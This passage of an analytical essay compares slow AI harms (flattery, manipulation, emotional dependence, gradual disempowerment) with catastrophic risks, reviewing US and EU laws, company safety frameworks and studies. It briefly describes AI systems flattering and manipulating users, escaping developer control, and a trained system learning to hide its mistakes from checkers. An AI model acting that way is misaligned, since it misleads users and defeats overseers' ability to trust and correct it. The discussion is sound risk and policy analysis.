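History suggests that societies can recover from severe harm. Civilisations have collapsed, but humanity has survived every time. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century without permanently ending European civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

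Covid supports her point about how fast a shock can spread, but it's also an example of recovery. Scientists in several countries developed vaccines within a year, partly because the same connections let them share data. The lesson for AI depends on whether a shock damages those connections, as a long blackout on three continents would, or leaves them working, as Covid mostly did.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, but disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike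 in 2023, partly over AI. He also thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely because countries differ. The EU has stronger protections for workers than the US does, and China's government has tighter control over technology.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says that damage gradually reduces society's capacity to correct itself. But she mostly assumes this loss of capacity rather than demonstrating it, and Jedlička is right that people's reactions could have the opposite effect. In the model above, a backlash could make the rate of repair rise with damage instead of falling.

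A backlash can also start without a disaster. Jedlička argues that people respond to how they interpret a technology, so workers may organise against AI if they blame it for layoffs, whether or not it caused them. This weakens the worry that slow harms will go unanswered because no single event draws attention to them. The backlash against AI infrastructure in the 2026 midterms gives his argument some support.

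However, much resistance works because somebody needs the people who are resisting. The writers won limits on AI because studios could not make their shows without them. A strike by people who have already been replaced puts no pressure on the employer. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, while people still have bargaining power, and weakest for the later stages that Kulveit and colleagues describe. He himself warns that past success in correcting course does not guarantee success with AI that is smarter than people, since we may have been lucky so far.

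*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with gradual problems as they emerge, even if a takeover or coup might leave them no time to respond. One answer is that they may have little time here too. Mowshowitz expects the process to be slow only compared with a sudden takeover, and thinks it could take just a few years, which is often how long new laws take. Another answer is competition. Bales points out that a country that limited AI on its own might fall behind its rivals. That pressure would be weaker if several large economies acted together, or if people turned out to prefer living in the country with limits.

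### What would count as evidence?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complicated to predict. She replies that the real world is complicated too, and calls for computer simulations and for monitoring to detect when harms are approaching a dangerous threshold. This plan is reasonable, but until somebody specifies the thresholds, almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm the theory. The following observations would be more informative.

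| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Slow harms amplify each other | Areas that lose jobs to AI then become more vulnerable to disinformation than similar areas | Each harm does about the same damage whether or not the others are present |
| Damage weakens society's ability to recover | Recovery from similar blackouts or cyberattacks takes longer each time | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |
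| Institutions serve people less when they need them less | Public services get worse as governments rely less on taxing wages | Governments tax AI's owners and maintain services |
| People can't take back control | Organisations keep AI in charge after it fails because nobody else can do the work | Organisations return decisions to people when AI does badly |

Recovery time is especially useful because researchers could measure it long before any collapse. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009) described how ecosystems and other complex systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Likewise, in the model above, a small disturbance fades half as fast when AI adds 9 points of damage a year as when it adds 6, even though damage looks stable in both cases. Real societies are much harder to measure, and their recovery could also slow for reasons unrelated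 to AI.

A loss of influence is harder to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment in military systems still needs a formal definition, and suggests that studies that follow these systems over time might reveal it before the worst effects occur. Such studies would need to look at disagreements, because while people like what AI-run institutions do for them, nobody can tell whether people are still in charge. The most informative cases will be those where most people want a decision reversed and the organisation that made it would lose money by reversing it.

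## How does the comparison affect what AI safety work puts first?

The comparison is a good reason to do more work on manipulation, flattery and emotional dependence, which the main AI safety laws cover poorly and AI companies address inconsistently. It is a much weaker reason to do less work on preventing catastrophes, because nobody has shown that slow harms are worse in expectation, and some of the most useful work would reduce both kinds of harm.

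### Vivid risks

People's fear of a risk depends on much more than how many people it kills. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts, whose rankings followed the number of deaths much more closely, ranked it 20th.

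Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of how the public saw a hazard. People dread a hazard if it seems uncontrollable and deadly and could kill many people at once. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Dread mattered more politically, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Slow harms from AI are unfamiliar in Slovic's sense, but few people dread a chatbot that flatters them, so these harms will probably get less political attention than a sudden disaster that does the same damage.

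Avoiding a vivid risk can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra deaths on US roads over the next 12 months, roughly six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Other researchers have disputed how many of these deaths came from people switching to cars, since stress may also have made people drive worse.

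People could make the same mistake with robotaxis. Suppose several cities banned them because of a horrifying crash, and people drove 100 million miles that robotaxis would have driven. At the rates Waymo reports, injury crashes over those miles would rise from 67 to 377.

However, Slovic thought the public was partly right. Death counts leave out things that people reasonably care about, such as whether the victims chose the risk and whether it threatens future generations. They also provide little information about disasters that haven't happened yet. Vividness is a poor guide to a harm's size, but a frightening risk may still be large.

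### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People often complain that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harms AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that made this complaint and called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

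The existential headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, people thought these harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

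People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Many of the immediate harms in the study, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, build up gradually, so the public already worries about slow harms more than Slovic's work might suggest.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines once, and they could use the rating scale to express worry about everything at the same time. Parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money, so they have to choose which risks to prioritize. The experiments can't show whether years of warnings have changed those choices.

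Other evidence suggests the same thing but is no more conclusive. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes an analysis of 2023, when two open letters about existential risk got enormous publicity and work on present harms also seems to have gained attention and resources. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 while signing several on deepfakes. That example is now dated, because he signed a different bill on catastrophic risks a year later, but he also signed a bill on companion chatbots within weeks of that one.

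The complaint is stronger when it concerns rules rather than media coverage, because a rule against one danger can make another worse. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. Such limits might keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, but they could also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies dominate the market.

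Campaigners trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may need to talk about slow harms to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They say messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern than these warnings do.

### What the laws count

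Two US state laws deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

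The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Under both laws, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage.

If a chatbot's bad advice cost 10 million people $500 each over a year, the total would be $5 billion, five times the threshold. The losses still wouldn't meet the definition, because they wouldn't come from a single incident and giving bad advice is not one of the three kinds of behaviour. Sixty suicides in different months, each after long conversations with a chatbot, wouldn't meet it either.

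The laws also leave out most of the accidents that people compare with slow harms. They apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. These limits almost certainly exclude the software in a robotaxi, and NHTSA would handle a fault that made hundreds of robotaxis crash on the same morning.

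These states deal with some slow harms through other laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report how often they refer users to crisis services. That number measures how many people in trouble the system detects. It doesn't measure how many people the system harms, but it should help to establish how many people at risk use these chatbots.

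The EU has a much lower threshold. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

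One death is enough to require a report, and the rule's word "indirectly" might cover a suicide that followed months of conversations with a chatbot. But somebody has to identify an incident or malfunction first. If a chatbot works as its maker intended and leaves millions of people slightly lonelier, there may be nothing to report. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

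The AI Act also covers systemic risk, but defines it more narrowly than usual. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Systemic risk ordinarily depends on how widely people use AI, but under the Act it also depends on how powerful the model is. A companion app that made a million teenagers dependent on it would pose a systemic risk in the ordinary sense, but probably not in the legal sense if it ran on a small, old model.

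The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how companies can meet their duties on systemic risk. CSET notes that they must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also consider other risks, and the code's examples include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power.

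| Rule | What counts | Can harm that builds up count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No, it must come from a single incident |
| EU "serious incident" | One death, serious harm to health, or certain other outcomes | Only if someone can identify an incident or malfunction |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, including harmful manipulation, and others that the company identifies | Yes |

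The code therefore comes closest to covering slow harms, though the word "strategic" limits its coverage. That word describes a government that uses AI to mislead voters better than it describes a chatbot that has learned to flatter people because they reward flattery.

### What AI companies track

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, in 2023, listed persuasion as one of its four main categories. Häggström explains that persuasion belonged there because an AI system seeking power could get people to act for it even if it had no robots.

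OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would address the problem in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. The new version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

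The last criterion rules out most slow harms, however large. A gradual loss of trust, for example, is not instantaneous, and people may be able to reverse it. This is partly reasonable, since a company can correct a slow harm after releasing a model but can't undo a pandemic. But the company can only correct the harm if it is measuring it after release.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Like the EU code, this threshold fits deliberate misuse better than flattery.

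Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and on AI that can do AI research. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. All three companies signed the EU code in 2025, so they have agreed to assess harmful manipulation whether or not their own frameworks include it.

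None of the three frameworks has a threshold for emotional dependence. The companies treat it as a question of how their products should behave.

| Company | Persuasion or manipulation in its framework | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed in April 2025 | Said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests of new models |
| Google DeepMind | Added in September 2025 | Its researchers have written about the danger, but the manipulation threshold doesn't cover it |
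| Anthropic | No threshold | Instructs Claude not to encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection |

Anthropic's instruction comes from the constitution it published in January 2026, a long statement of how it wants Claude to behave. For example, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI also tells ChatGPT not to isolate people from the rest of their lives.

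These rules are sensible, but they are easier to write than to test over 200 conversations. Companies are also freer to release a model that does badly on such tests. A catastrophic-risk framework usually commits the company to adding safeguards before release, whereas a poor score for emotional reliance may be one consideration among many. After withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. Outsiders can't easily tell how often it has blocked a release for this reason.

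### The case for putting slow harms first

So many people use chatbots that a small effect on each could add up to a large harm. Researchers have also directly observed some of the mechanisms behind such harm, whereas nobody has observed an AI system taking over the world. Randomised experiments have shown that chatbots can shift political opinions and that flattering ones make people less willing to repair a relationship.

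Slow harms are also less likely to be corrected. When a robotaxi hits a child, a regulator investigates, reporters ask questions and the company has a strong reason to find the fault. But a chatbot user may give a thumbs up to an answer that confirms a false belief. The company then wrongly concludes that the answer was good, and nobody outside the company finds out about the harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly because organisations had to learn how to use them. On this view, people will keep control of AI, and the main dangers will come from people and companies using it for their own ends. Inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust would then matter far more than catastrophes.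 Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking of safety priorities depends on their forecast. If AI is likely to escape people's control, it is not very reassuring that factories took 40 years to make good use of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing a worldview and have not tried to answer every objection.

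Some other arguments for this ranking are now out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommended concentrating on more urgent harms partly because progress in AI seemed to be slowing. It said there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. AI has kept improving quickly since then, so the claim that dangerous AI is decades away is no longer a good reason to put slow harms first, though the fact that slow harms are already happening still is.

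Richards and colleagues compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. They also point out that society spends little on preventing asteroid strikes, although a large one could wipe us out. But the asteroid example partly supports people who worry about extinction, because spending little was reasonable only after astronomers had checked that the risk was low. They have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wide enough to cause a global disaster, and NASA changed the path of a small one in 2022.

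Nobody has been able to do the same for AI. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. That is much higher than the tiny probabilities involved in a Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures are guesses, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model. They are right, but the same criticism applies to any figure for AI's effect on the life satisfaction of 500 million people.

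### The case for keeping catastrophes first

The main argument for putting catastrophes first is that some of them are permanent. If a chatbot turns out to make people lonelier, its maker can change it and most users will probably recover, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone. Such a risk deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and people have to deal with it before they have the kind of evidence that exists for slow harms.

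A second argument for putting catastrophes first is that few people work on them. Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, a field that concentrates on catastrophic risk. Many thousands of economists, psychologists and pollsters study wages, loneliness and trust, and some of their work applies to AI. But few of them can see what happens inside a chatbot company, so long-term studies of users may be as neglected as anything in AI safety.

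Neglect can matter as much as the size of a problem. To use invented numbers, suppose slow harms cost 5 million WELLBYs a year and that the world spends $100 million a year on reducing them. Catastrophes have an expected cost of 20 million WELLBYs a year, and the world spends $500 million on preventing them. Doubling the spending on either would reduce that harm by 1%. Then an extra $100 million saves

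$$0.01\times 5{,}000{,}000=50{,}000$$

WELLBYs if it goes to slow harms, and

$$\frac{0.01\times 20{,}000{,}000}{5}=40{,}000$$

if it goes to catastrophes. The smaller problem is the slightly better use of the money. But if doubling the spending on catastrophes reduced the risk by 2%, the second figure would be 80,000, and catastrophes would come first. Showing that one kind of harm is larger therefore doesn't settle where the next researcher should work.

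The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Anyone who counts that as a loss on the same scale as present deaths will put preventing extinction first under a very wide range of assumptions, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today may not.

Engineers also seem to have clearer tasks in preventing catastrophes. A company can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, then train it to refuse or block its answers. Engineers can't fix the labour share, because it depends on taxes, competition and bargaining power. Most of the useful work on wealth belongs to governments, and it would be odd for AI safety researchers to take it over.

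This argument applies less well to other harms on both lists. Häggström, who takes existential risk very seriously, says nobody has presented a convincing plan for making sure that a superhuman AI shares our goals. It is much easier to measure how often a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. If clear tasks should come first, then reducing sycophancy should rank above much research on superintelligence.

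### Two communities

The dispute is partly social. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, while AI safety researchers mostly study catastrophic risk. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had thought the two terms meant the same thing until he learned that the groups despised each other.

Häggström expected equal hostility from AI ethics and AI safety researchers, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. In conversation, AI safety researchers almost never objected to work on ethics, but were annoyed at being told that their own work was harmful. Häggström says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, which may have affected whom he talked to. People who already have the attention of governments and AI companies also have less reason to complain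 about being ignored.

He notes that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Interest in one field can make people care more about AI's effects in general, which may benefit the other field. He also objects to calling one set of concerns near-term and the other long-term, because many experts expect extremely capable AI within years. Slow harms make these labels even less useful. A change in workers' health or public trust could take 20 years to appear, so the supposedly near-term problem may take longer to appear than the long-term one.

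### Work that serves both aims

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Their general aim is resilience, the ability to absorb harm without losing what matters most. Their proposals include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, requiring developers to be transparent, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. Slow harms are also less likely to become irreversible in a society that repairs damage quickly.

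They admit that another set of their proposals could backfire. Releasing powerful models openly and encouraging more competitors would spread power more widely, but would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Restricting AI to a few companies makes those companies easier to watch, but it concentrates wealth and leaves many businesses dependent on the same few models. Goodwill between the two communities will not remove this conflict.

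Research on manipulation can protect voters and lonely users now, and it would also make it harder for a hostile AI to recruit people. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction a global priority, still support efforts to detect manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended.

Research on sycophancy also applies to a risk from much more capable systems. If training rewarded such a system for pleasing people, it might learn to hide its mistakes from those who check its work. Finding a way to reward what is true or useful, and not just what looks good, would make progress on both problems.

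One reason to start with manipulation and sycophancy is that this work can both reduce slow harms and prevent physical accidents, but other projects shouldn't have to do both to get funding. Better security at laboratories that handle dangerous germs doesn't help lonely people, but it may be one of the best ways to save lives. And not every project that claims to serve both aims is a good use of money.

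### What could change

Companies could follow users for a year or more, instead of judging answers one at a time, which misses slow harm. A trial big enough to detect a change of 0.01 points in average life satisfaction would need more than a million people. But researchers who looked for serious harm to a minority could manage with far fewer. Suppose that 1% of people become severely isolated in a given year, and that a flattering chatbot raises this to 1.1%. In a trial that compared it with a less flattering version, the number needed in each group would be

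$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.011\times0.989)}{0.001^2}\approx 163{,}000.$$

Among 500 million users, an increase of that size would mean 500,000 more severely isolated people. The trial would raise ethical questions, since most users don't expect to take part in research on their mental health. But companies already test different versions of their products on users without asking them, often to see which version people use more.

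Independent researchers also need access to usage data, so that they don't have to rely on what companies choose to publish. EU law already lets approved researchers request data from the largest social networks and search engines, and governments could create something similar for chatbots. Researchers could send queries to a secure system that returns only aggregate figures, such as the share of users whose conversations about one belief became more extreme over six months, so they would not need to read people's conversations.

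Laws could cover patterns of harm as well as single incidents. Drug companies have to send regulators regular summaries of side effects, because a single case may not prove that a drug is dangerous. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to report the rate of certain failures per million conversations, using the same definitions each year. Reporting would cost little compared with developing the models, and it would let regulators see whether a problem was growing before it led to deaths.

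Companies could train chatbots on people's considered judgement instead of their first reaction. A company might ask users a month later whether they were glad they followed a piece of advice, and give that answer more weight than the thumbs up they clicked at the time. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version with AI shopping assistants. Assistants trained on ratings from raters who had first seen the simulated consequences of a purchase were more useful than those trained on immediate ratings.

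Delayed feedback wouldn't catch everything, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a month later will say the chatbot helped. Companies would also have to check whether what a chatbot tells people is accurate, as well as asking them later whether they are glad they heard it.
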